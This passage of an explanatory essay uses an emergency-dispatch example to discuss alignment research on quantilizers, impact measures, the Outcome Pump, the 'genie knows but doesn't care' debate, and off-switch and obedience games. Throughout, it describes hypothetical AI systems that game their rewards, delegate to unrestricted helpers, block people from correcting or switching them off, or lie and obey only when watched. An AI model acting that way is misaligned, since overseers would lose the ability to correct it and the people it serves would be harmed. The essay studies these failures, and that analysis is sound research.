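Suppose the assistant accepts any response that gives at least a 95% chance of help arriving in time. On the earlier numbers, one vehicle gives a 90% chance and fails, while two give 99% and pass. Larger responses, up to the whole fleet, also pass because the threshold sets no upper limit on the size of the response. An assistant that considered small responses first would stop at two vehicles, but one that considered "all units" first would send them all, and both would be following the rule. Raising the threshold to 99.995% would make matters worse, because even the assistant that started small would have to send five vehicles.

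A designer could add a rule that the assistant must use the fewest vehicles that reach the threshold. This works for vehicles, but only because the designer already knows to conserve them.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because handing the job to something that pursues it without limit is a very effective way to reach a threshold. An assistant that needed only a 95% chance of success could therefore meet its own standard by passing the call to a program that sends everything.

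### Charging for side effects

Soares lists two ways to restrain the broom besides mild optimisation. Conservatism would keep it away from absurd strategies, and an impact measure would prevent large consequences that nobody had anticipated.

The charge of 0.02 per vehicle in the emergency calculation was a penalty for a single side effect that the designer had thought of. An impact measure is more ambitious, because it takes points off for any large change to the world, so that nobody has to list the harms in advance:

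score = chance that help arrives in time − λ × size of the change

Here λ (lambda) sets how heavily changes count. The designer still has to define what counts as a change, and the definition can have gaps. If it counts only emergency vehicles on the road, the assistant can summon forty taxis or telephone every neighbour without penalty. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's observation that a system which optimises some variables will often set the ones left out to extreme values. A penalty adds to the variables the system takes into account, but leaves the rest unconstrained. Soares also points out that a broom could meet the technical definition of being suspended while a helper it had built went on filling the cauldron. Similarly, an assistant could keep its own impact small by getting another program to send the vehicles.

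The designer must also choose a baseline to measure the change against, and the natural one is what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. Against that baseline, saving a speaker who would otherwise have died is a very large change, with effects that last for years. If λ is high enough, the assistant does nothing, and the safety measure itself has caused an under-response. Exempting the speaker's survival from the penalty would solve this, but the designer would then have to specify which changes are welcome, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

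Uncertainty about the goal can also make a machine cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reports that a machine that is unsure what people value, and learns it from them, will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know.

### Sampling from what people ordinarily do

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit based on human behaviour. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and chooses among them at random, favouring those people take more often. With *q* = 1 it copies people, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people at least sometimes do.

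In an invented example, dispatchers send one vehicle 70% of the time, two 25%, three 4.9%, and the whole fleet 0.1%. A quantilizer whose only goal is for help to arrive in time ranks the fleet first, then three vehicles, then two, then one. With *q* = 0.1, it keeps the top-ranked tenth of what dispatchers do, which consists of the 0.1% for the fleet, the 4.9% for three vehicles, and 5 of the 25 percentage points for two. Dividing these shares by 0.1 gives its probabilities, so it sends two vehicles 50% of the time, three 49% and the fleet 1%, while a maximiser with the same goal always sends the fleet.

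The same division limits the harm. If D(a) is the probability that a dispatcher takes action *a*, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × C(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, or ten times when *q* = 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know what C is, so the same bound covers road accidents, exhausted crews and harms nobody has thought of, provided ordinary dispatchers keep those harms low.

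If the only harm comes from leaving the city with no vehicles, the bound is exact, because the quantilizer sends the whole fleet on 1% of calls and dispatchers send it on 0.1%. If the harm rises with each vehicle sent and the fleet has forty, the bound is much too high, because the quantilizer sends 2.87 vehicles on average, about twice the dispatchers' 1.39.

The table shows how the assistant's behaviour changes with *q*. The last column subtracts the earlier 0.02 per vehicle, which the assistant ignores.

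| q | Fleet goes out | Help arrives in time | Average vehicles | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies dispatchers) | 0.1% | 92.7% | 1.4 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 95.5% | 1.8 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99.5% | 2.9 | 0.937 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.9% | 6.7 | 0.865 |
| 0.001 (same as a maximiser) | 100% | nearly 100% | 40 | 0.200 |

At *q* = 0.1 the assistant comes close to 0.95, the best score in the earlier calculation. The maximiser gains the last half percentage point of reliability by emptying the city on every call. The best setting in this example is *q* = 0.3, which scores 0.946, but finding it requires a figure for the harm that the designer forgot to include. Without that figure, the designer can only choose what multiple of the ordinary level of harm to tolerate.

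Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any strategy that makes no action more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is among people, as *When to use quantilization* explains. MIRI adds that a satisficer could build a maximiser, but a quantilizer may avoid this because people rarely do it, which makes it improbable under the ordinary distribution.

### Where the guarantee runs out

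The bound is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it is based on. A quantilizer using the records of England's ambulance services under their old response-time target would start from an over-response and add to it.

The records also need to come from similar calls. Dispatchers who send a whole fleet are presumably responding to something like a train crash. If the records mix train crashes with ordinary shouts for help, the quantilizer will send the fleet to one in a hundred ordinary shouts and fail to send it to 99 in a hundred train crashes. Separating the records by what the dispatcher knew at the time would reduce both errors, but the assistant would first have to recognise what kind of call it has.

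MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. One possible reason is that the increases in risk multiply. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, each of which a dispatcher would make once in a thousand times. Dispatchers would cause it once in a billion times. An assistant that quantilizes each choice separately with *q* = 0.1 could make each one ten times as likely, and so cause the disaster once in a million times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how costs arise. It also gives an algorithm for finding the policy and concludes that finding it is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

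Less obviously, the guarantee also depends on what the designer left out of the score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true value of an action into the score that the designer wrote down and a hidden remainder. If the remainder can only lower the true value, and ordinary behaviour loses at most *k* points to it on average, the quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus *k/q*. If the remainder can also be a benefit of any size, this guarantee disappears, and copying people is the only strategy that still has one. Dispatchers' behaviour might then look harmless on average only because a large hidden benefit from sending one vehicle cancels a large hidden harm from sending three. The quantilizer would stop sending one vehicle but still send three, so nothing would offset the harm.

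Carey also tested the idea in three computer games, rewarding each agent for something slightly different from the real aim. The maximising agents exploited the reward in all three. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but scored for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In another, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward but scored for leaning forward, so it leaned over and fell. In video pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored points indefinitely but was not what the designer wanted.

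The quantilizers, which learned from recorded human play, did better than the maximisers on the real aim in every game. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain copying in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents only approximated a true quantilizer, because they had seen only samples of human play, not the full distribution. These are small tests, but they give more reason to limit a maximiser than to prefer a quantilizer over an assistant that copies experienced dispatchers.

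### Language models that choose among good answers

Language models can also take the top option or sample among good ones. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and score every possible next token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes each way of picking a token as a choice of probability distribution. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the token with the highest score, while sampling spreads it over several tokens but still favours those with high scores. The usual exponential formula turns the three token scores in the paper's example (3, 2 and 0) into probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

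The resemblance to a quantilizer is limited. A model trained only to predict text scores each token by how likely it is in that place, while a quantilizer also needs to rank options by how well they serve a goal. If such a model always chose the most likely option, it would send the single ambulance that most dispatchers send.

Best-of-N sampling uses that second ranking. A program draws N responses from a model, scores them and keeps the best. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the model, because it has to appear among the N draws. Drawing ten times from the invented dispatchers and keeping the best would send the fleet on just under 1% of calls, three vehicles on 39%, two on 57% and one on 3%, which is close to the result for *q* = 0.1.

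The same comment mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. A large change in the probability of a rare action can have little effect on this average. An assistant that copied the dispatchers, except that it sent the fleet on 10% of calls, would have a KL divergence of 0.37. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.50, although it is a tenth as likely to empty the city. A penalty on the average therefore does not protect against a rare and very harmful action the way the quantilizer does.

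It is less clear how to train a quantilizer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a related proposal, for AI systems that value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. A system that isn't risk-averse would value a 50% chance of seizing everything as highly as a guaranteed half, so it would take a lot to persuade it to cooperate. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's authors said that how to train a quantilizer is "an open problem".

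Risk aversion alone would not stop the broom. A risk-averse agent still maximises expected value, and the broom's score already stops rising when the cauldron is full. An extra pail poses no risk to that score, because a wet floor cannot lower it.

### What a limit can do when the guess is wrong

Critics can object that all these limits reduce performance without bringing the assistant closer to what the speaker wanted. The example of the invented dispatchers shows both problems. With *q* = 0.1, help arrives too late on about 5 calls in 1,000, whereas a maximiser would be late on almost none. The person on the ladder, who wanted somebody from the kitchen, gets two or three ambulances. The quantilizer also never sends just one vehicle, although dispatchers usually do.

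The quantilizer may even discard the behaviour that would have helped most. Many dispatchers ask a question before sending help. If the assistant's objective counts only the chance of help arriving in time, asking first ranks low because it causes delay, so the quantilizer drops it along with the option of sending a single ambulance. A better objective would keep the question, but the designer would first have to recognise why it was valuable.

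Supporters of mild optimisation can accept all this, because they aim to limit the damage when the objective is wrong. The quantilizer uses the same objective as the maximiser, so it is just as wrong about what the person on the ladder wants. But the maximiser leaves no vehicles for everyone else, while the quantilizer leaves at least 37 of the 40 on 99 calls in 100.

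## The mother in the burning building: does a capable machine know what we mean?

Instead of limiting the assistant's effort, a designer could try to correct its objective by adding the conditions the speaker took for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the best-known argument that this is harder than it looks.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a time machine called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until events turn out as its user specified. The user gives each possible future a probability of being reset by entering a function, not by talking to the machine. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, so the user makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way.

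The device has no plan and no malice, because all it does is filter. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome and R(o) is its chance of being reset, the probability that events finally settle on that outcome is

P′(o) = P(o) × (1 − R(o)) / Σ P(x) × (1 − R(x))

where *x* ranges over all the possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firefighter has a 1% chance of carrying the mother to the pavement and the gas main has a 0.1% chance of exploding. Otherwise she stays inside. The Pump always resets if she stays inside, resets 99% of the time if she reaches the pavement, and resets 50% of the time if she lands across the street. The rescue then has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and the explosion 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. An explosion that was ten times less likely than a rescue has become five times more likely, and happens 83% of the time.

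The user could add that the mother must be alive, but she might survive with terrible burns. Ruling out burns would still allow a future in which the firefighter dies saving her. Yudkowsky also gives the Pump an Emergency Regret Button, and the Pump resets almost every future in which the user presses it. The button ought to cover everything the user forgot to list, but a burning beam kills the user as they reach for it. The Pump doesn't reset this future because the user died before pressing the button.

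A designer who tried to patch the emergency assistant in this way would have similar trouble. If the limit is three vehicles, the assistant may send the last three available in the city. If it must leave ten behind, it may leave the ten whose crews are about to finish their shifts. If it loses points whenever the speaker says "stop", it can hang up before the speaker says it.

Each condition rules out some bad outcomes but doesn't rank those that remain. The thought experiment therefore shows that a short list of conditions is unsafe when something searches hard enough to reach outcomes the list doesn't cover. It doesn't show that a complete list is impossible. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture every judgement a person would make, but expects it to be very long.

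The Pump never receives a request in English, so the story also leaves open what a machine that understands language would do. A neighbour asked to get someone's mother out of a fire might help or pretend not to hear, but would not consider blowing up the building. A long dispute followed over whether a capable machine would be more like the neighbour or the Pump.

### Too clever to misread

Yudkowsky had also imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal he was criticising, objected in 2006 that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

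Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed this into a general argument. His main example is a machine programmed to maximise human happiness that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. A machine able to force this on humanity would have to reason extremely well, so it would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities can be wrong, and it sometimes has to cut its searches short. Its makers' protest that they never meant this would be strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. The story works only if the machine carries on as though its conclusions could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argues that no coherent machine could hold it while knowing that it makes mistakes.

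In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has presumably ignored evidence on other occasions too, so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have made similar arguments.

This argument is quite persuasive when applied to the plea. An assistant that took "Help!" to mean "send forty vehicles" would probably misread requests for taxis and groceries too, and its developers would notice long before they connected it to emergency dispatch. If it did send them, it should recognize its mistake when the caller said, "No, stop, I just needed a hand!"

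One commenter on the longer version imagined programmers who write a goal called B001 when they want another, B002. A superintelligent machine may work out that they would prefer B002, but the commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would switch. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the position his paper had refuted. Another reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, says that Yudkowsky never imagined a machine so sure of itself that it would ignore objections. In his view, the machine would hear the protests, understand them and update its beliefs without changing what it did.

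This seems to answer Loosemore if the machine has a fixed objective. The protest is evidence about what the makers want, but the machine may already understand that correctly, in which case the protest reveals no mistake in its reasoning. Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine that arrived at its goal by interpreting the words "make people happy", because the protest is then evidence that it interpreted them wrongly.

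Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about code that checks the machine's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought such code was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine required to check before acting would rewire them before it checked. He is right that a strict rule to ask first would block that plan, and that designers can rank efficiency below obedience to the rule. But then the machine is safe because somebody designed it well, which is a weaker claim than that its intelligence would make it safe.

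### Knowing and not caring

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Here "knows" need only mean that the machine correctly predicts what people want, while "cares" refers to what its choices aim at. The expected-value formula represents beliefs and goals separately, as P and V. Better understanding improves P but doesn't change V if the objective is fixed.

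Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the speaker wants one vehicle and thinks there is a 1% chance they want forty. If V is the number of vehicles that arrive, and every vehicle sent arrives, sending one scores 1 and sending forty scores 40, so the assistant sends forty whatever it believes the speaker wants. If V is instead 1 when the number sent matches the number wanted, and 0 otherwise, sending one has an expected score of 0.99 and sending forty has an expected score of 0.01, so the assistant sends one, even though its beliefs are the same.

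This also weakens Loosemore's point about the machine's history. An assistant with false beliefs about traffic will send ambulances by slow routes, and the results will expose the error. But an assistant that values vehicles too highly can accurately predict traffic, injuries and the speaker's annoyance, so its predictions need no correction.

Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply tell the machine to do what people mean, because they have to write an early system's goal before it is clever enough to interpret them. That goal governs what the system later turns itself into, and they can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have built it. The instruction "do what we mean" would also have to be written as code, and the programmers could get that code wrong. Soares makes the same basic point in *The Value Learning Problem*, where he argues that a superintelligent machine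 will act as programmed, which may fit poorly with what people intended.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda gives a human parallel. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the aim of the process that made them without adopting it, which shows that understanding an aim does not guarantee being motivated by it. The example does not show how often machines will understand an aim without adopting it when their developers are trying to prevent that.

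The slogan covers two different faults. The machine may pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote, when they wrote the wrong one, or it may have acquired a goal that nobody wrote. Either could explain forty ambulances, and so could a plain misunderstanding. Three observations would help to tell them apart:

| Why the assistant sends forty | Its answer when asked how many the speaker wants | What it does when told "one is enough" | What the designers' score favours |
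|---|---|---|---|
| It misunderstands the speaker | Forty | Sends one | Whatever the speaker wants |
| Its designers wrote the wrong objective | One | Sends forty | Forty |
| Training gave it an unintended goal | One | Sends forty | One |

The table assumes that the assistant answers honestly and believes the correction. A system with the wrong goal might give false answers, or obey only when watched, so the tests are better at exposing a wrong goal than at confirming a right one. An assistant that sends one ambulance may be trying to do what the speaker wants or to win the approval of whoever reviews the call, and on most calls both goals would lead it to do the same thing.

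A machine can prevent people from correcting it without knowing that they object. The Outcome Pump has no beliefs, yet it stops its user from pressing the Regret Button because it filters out futures in which they press it. We could reasonably infer that knowledge if an assistant planned by predicting what people will do.

### What language models changed

In his argument about timing, Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to write the goal before machines understood much language, which proved wrong. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss ethical problems sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to handle language this well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had warmly endorsed someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence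 in English".

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. His argument concerned an intermediate task that MIRI had called value identification, which means producing a function that gives the value of any outcome in a form programmers can use. A machine might understand human values without supplying such a function, since it could lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to supplying one, because people could ask it which outcomes were good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had believed AI would fail to understand them.

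Barnett supports his reading of the older worry with MIRI's own examples. In his essay, Yudkowsky measures a wish against the judgements its user would make, which suggests that ordinary human judgement is good enough. In the talk about the overflowing cauldron, Soares first raised the difficulty that Mickey had left out most of what he cared about. A language model could now supply many of those missing terms. If asked to compare sending one ambulance with sending forty for a broken hip, it would very probably mention the other patients even if nobody had listed them.

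In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step. Yudkowsky said he had always regarded giving a machine accurate beliefs as the theoretically straightforward part and shaping its preferences as the hard part. The complexity of wishes mattered, he argued, because it meant designers had to get more into the machine's preferences. With an unreliable method, that is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single yes-or-no fact. Barnett answered that he had never claimed Yudkowsky thought otherwise.

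A commenter then restated the disagreement in terms of how much information designers have to put into a machine. If human values are complex, nobody will get them into a machine by luck. But a program might need only the short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. The reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context and is slower than the machine, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and use all its information about the situation.

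Stephen McAleese gave a more concrete reason to think that understanding can influence motivation. Developers who train a model on people's judgements often use a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. In a paper he cites, the reward model starts out as a copy of the trained language model, so it should begin with everything the language model has learned. In the emergency example, V would be built from the same knowledge as P, whereas the programmers of the machine Bensinger described had to write V themselves. Starting from that knowledge doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue what the reward model scores highly, or that the scores will be right for unusual plans.

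Vojta Kovařík, who sided with MIRI, made the remaining worry easier to test. He was willing to say that current language models care about people's preferences, but he doubted that powerful systems would do so robustly, without also caring about other things, learning to seek approval instead, or failing under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without adding filters on inputs or outputs.

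Stronger optimisation makes a reward model's errors matter more. Suppose each plan has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad but getting the model's top score. An assistant comparing three ordinary responses will encounter such a plan on about 0.3% of calls. An assistant searching 10,000 plans will almost certainly find at least one, and may well choose it, even though the reward model is just as accurate. An ordinary person's errors of judgement may therefore be tolerable in a system that considers a few familiar options but dangerous in one that searches widely.

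Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is less worried about hidden motives. He grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises much as a person's would. He concedes that this doesn't show smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. One commenter on his 2023 post asked how anyone who says that models don't really care could know this. The challenge is fair, but it applies equally to people who say that models do care. Good behaviour on familiar requests fits both views, so the most informative cases would be those where a model knows what the user wants but something in its training rewards a different action.

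The argument over what MIRI used to believe has been harder to settle. Yudkowsky has since added a note to his essay denying that it was a parable about AI, but one reviewer of Barnett's post found that denial implausible. A year later, Barnett blamed his own careless wording for much of the confusion and restated his point more simply. He said that people around 2015 had often imagined an AI that would follow a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme, while current language models usually do what the user intends.

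He seems to be right on that narrower point. A modern language model is unlikely to take "Help!" as a request for every vehicle in the city. But the assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking had also interpreted its user's request correctly, so understanding intent does not by itself make an agent safe for other people.

### Instructions for a willing superintelligence

Both sides of this exchange assume that people have wishes about the options a machine might consider, even if those wishes are hard to write down. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, questions this assumption in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter written for a 2026 collection. He argues that even a superintelligence willing to follow instructions would be hard to instruct, because it would have options that people could not have imagined and that fit human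 concepts badly. He mostly sets aside whether it would take instructions too literally.

Nobody can give a direct example of an option beyond human imagination, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and cannot help when colonies start to die. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

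In later memoirs, humans are restricted to prevent such excesses. Those who may act only in ways the ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but must not develop an antifungal drug. Those who may only give information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection to them. The colonies still suffer under these restrictions. The anteater farms are an over-response to the plea for help, and each restriction leads to an under-response.

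Several of these examples are less convincing than the others because they concern only the means of helping. Ants can't understand an antifungal, but they would presumably prefer a living colony to a dead one. Patients agree to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, because they understand that they will sleep through the operation and wake up. A willing superintelligence might likewise explain what a treatment would do for the person who shouted for help, even if nobody could follow the science.

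Conitzer's last memoir presents a harder case, in which a council of humans tries to work out whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light so that they age slowly and can watch other colonies develop. The ants have no opinion, and Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what they would want. To understand the choice, they would have to become a different kind of creature. If the council fell back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants, which is not how people usually think of aligning AI.

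Conitzer considers several reasons why people might not end up in the ants' position. AI may never get far enough ahead, for instance, though he doubts this given how recently humans appeared. People may also be able to understand any important choice with enough time and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He also thinks many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind, and that their work may be valuable for those.

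An emergency dispatcher is a modest system by this standard. Everyone involved understands ambulances, fire engines and help from the kitchen, so if the assistant is unsure which one the speaker wants, it can ask. Conitzer's problem would arise only if the assistant could offer something that the speaker could not understand even as an outcome. The speaker would then be unable to answer a clarifying question.

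## A machine that treats the request as evidence

Putting Russell's proposal into practice requires a rule for how a request, a correction or a long silence should change the machine's beliefs about what the person wants.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the proposal as what is now called the assistance game. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour. On its own, this method could teach a robot to want coffee every morning, when it should learn that its owner wants coffee. It also assumes that people behave as if they were alone, for example by making coffee as efficiently as possible without stopping to show the robot where the spare supplies are.

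In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same score. The score depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and a quantity θ (theta) that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how likely each possible value is. In each round, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Because both try to maximize the total score, the robot gains nothing by misreading the person, who benefits from making θ easy to infer.

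An order *o* changes the robot's beliefs through Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that a person who wanted it would give that order:

P(θ | o) ∝ P(o | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the robot must then scale the results to add up to 1.

The emergency calculation began with probabilities of 0.50 for a medical emergency, 0.10 for a fire and 0.40 for something trivial. Suppose the speaker now shouts "No, stop, I just needed a hand!", and that 2% of people in a medical emergency would shout this, 1% of people in a fire and 60% of people with a trivial problem. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.010, 0.001 and 0.240. Scaled to sum to 1, these make the chance of a trivial problem about 96% and the chance of a medical emergency about 4%, so a different action now serves the same aim.

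The result here depends mostly on the three invented percentages. They are a model of how people behave, and the robot needs such a model before it can learn anything from an order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to study teaching. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the person does the same here, a robot that starts with no idea of θ and assumes they are choosing as they would alone will infer a clear preference and make 90 more, for a total of about 46.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they are almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up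 0.02 points on their own items to gain about 4 overall. A person on a ladder has the same reason to shout "Hold the ladder!" instead of "Help!" if they can manage the longer phrase.

### Why the robot leaves its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective generally scores higher if it prevents people from switching it off, as the broom did. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot with an uncertain objective the same opportunity. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which scores 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the uncertainty as an opening move by chance that sets the plan's value, which the person knows but the robot does not.

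Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to an error-free person is worth 4 points more than acting, because four times in ten the person stops a plan that would have lost 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the plan could be either good or bad. Even a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would gain a little by deferring.

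The person's choice has to depend on whether the plan is good. If lightning struck the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1 point, and the robot would do better to act.

People fall somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. In the last row of the table, deferring is worth less than acting once *e* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the gain and the loss are equal and the robot gives its plan a probability *p* above one half of being good, it defers only while

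e < 1 − p

The machine defers to a person who is wrong less often than it expects to be itself. At 95% confidence it tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, and at 99% confidence only 1%. If it is certain, it acts without deferring when it expects the person to make any mistakes at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

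They also use a more forgiving model of human error than a flat rate. In their version, the chance that the person allows a plan worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 5, the person makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 point is. This suits a person who is careless about small things. It may not suit someone shouting for help, who could well make their worst mistakes when the most is at stake.

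In the paper's calculations, making the robot more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to defer, but uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified also made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. An emergency assistant that doubted everything would return every decision to a person who had asked for help because they could not cope alone.

### Obeying orders or inferring what they are for

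The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In practice, the robot has to learn from the person who gives it orders, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects obedience. In the paper's model, the person gives an order in every round and the robot decides whether to follow it. An obedient robot always does, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best.

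If the robot's model of the person is correct, and it acts on the average of its updated beliefs, inferring never does worse on average than obeying, because the inferring robot can still choose to follow the order. Inferring does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. But the robot can improve on the order only by sometimes disobeying it, so designers cannot get the full benefit of inference from a robot that always obeys.

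Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions, each scored on ten features. As the robot learned, its advantage over the obedient robot grew and its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one. When the person made more errors, the robot learned more slowly, because careless orders are weaker evidence, but it eventually gained more, because there were more mistakes to avoid.

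These results depend on the robot's model including the features that matter to the speaker. Suppose an emergency assistant can send zero, one or forty vehicles, and its model of the speaker contains only a weight on the number of vehicles. A positive weight makes forty the best choice and a negative weight makes zero the best, so no weight makes one vehicle the best choice. When the speaker orders one ambulance, the weight that best fits the order is slightly negative, so an assistant relying on it sends nothing. Adding a second feature for whether anyone arrives would fix this.

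The simulations showed the same asymmetry. Robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the full advantage over simple obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features when in doubt.

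They also found that a simpler robot is safer than the one that is best in theory. The simpler robot assumes people have whichever preferences make their orders so far most probable, ignoring what it believed beforehand. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it always follows a first order that would be best under some set of preferences, and it acts the same even if its designers have misjudged how error-prone people are.

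The first property also provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing a feature, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The assistant with the single weight would fail the test as soon as someone asked for one ambulance.

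A household robot may receive thousands of orders from its owner, but an emergency assistant may only ever hear one shout from a given speaker. The assistant therefore has little chance to come to know what the speaker wants better than the speaker does. That is a reason for it to obey explicit orders, although a bare "Help!" specifies very little about what to do.

### Reading the designer's objective as evidence

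Designers also leave things out, and a robot can treat their mistakes in the same way. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written objective is an observation about what the designer meant, and that the robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that would produce good behaviour in those situations:

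P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here a larger β means a more reliable designer. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a range of objectives the designer might have intended. Any two objectives that would have led to the same behaviour in training explain the written objective equally well, so the robot cannot use that evidence to rule out one in favour of the other.

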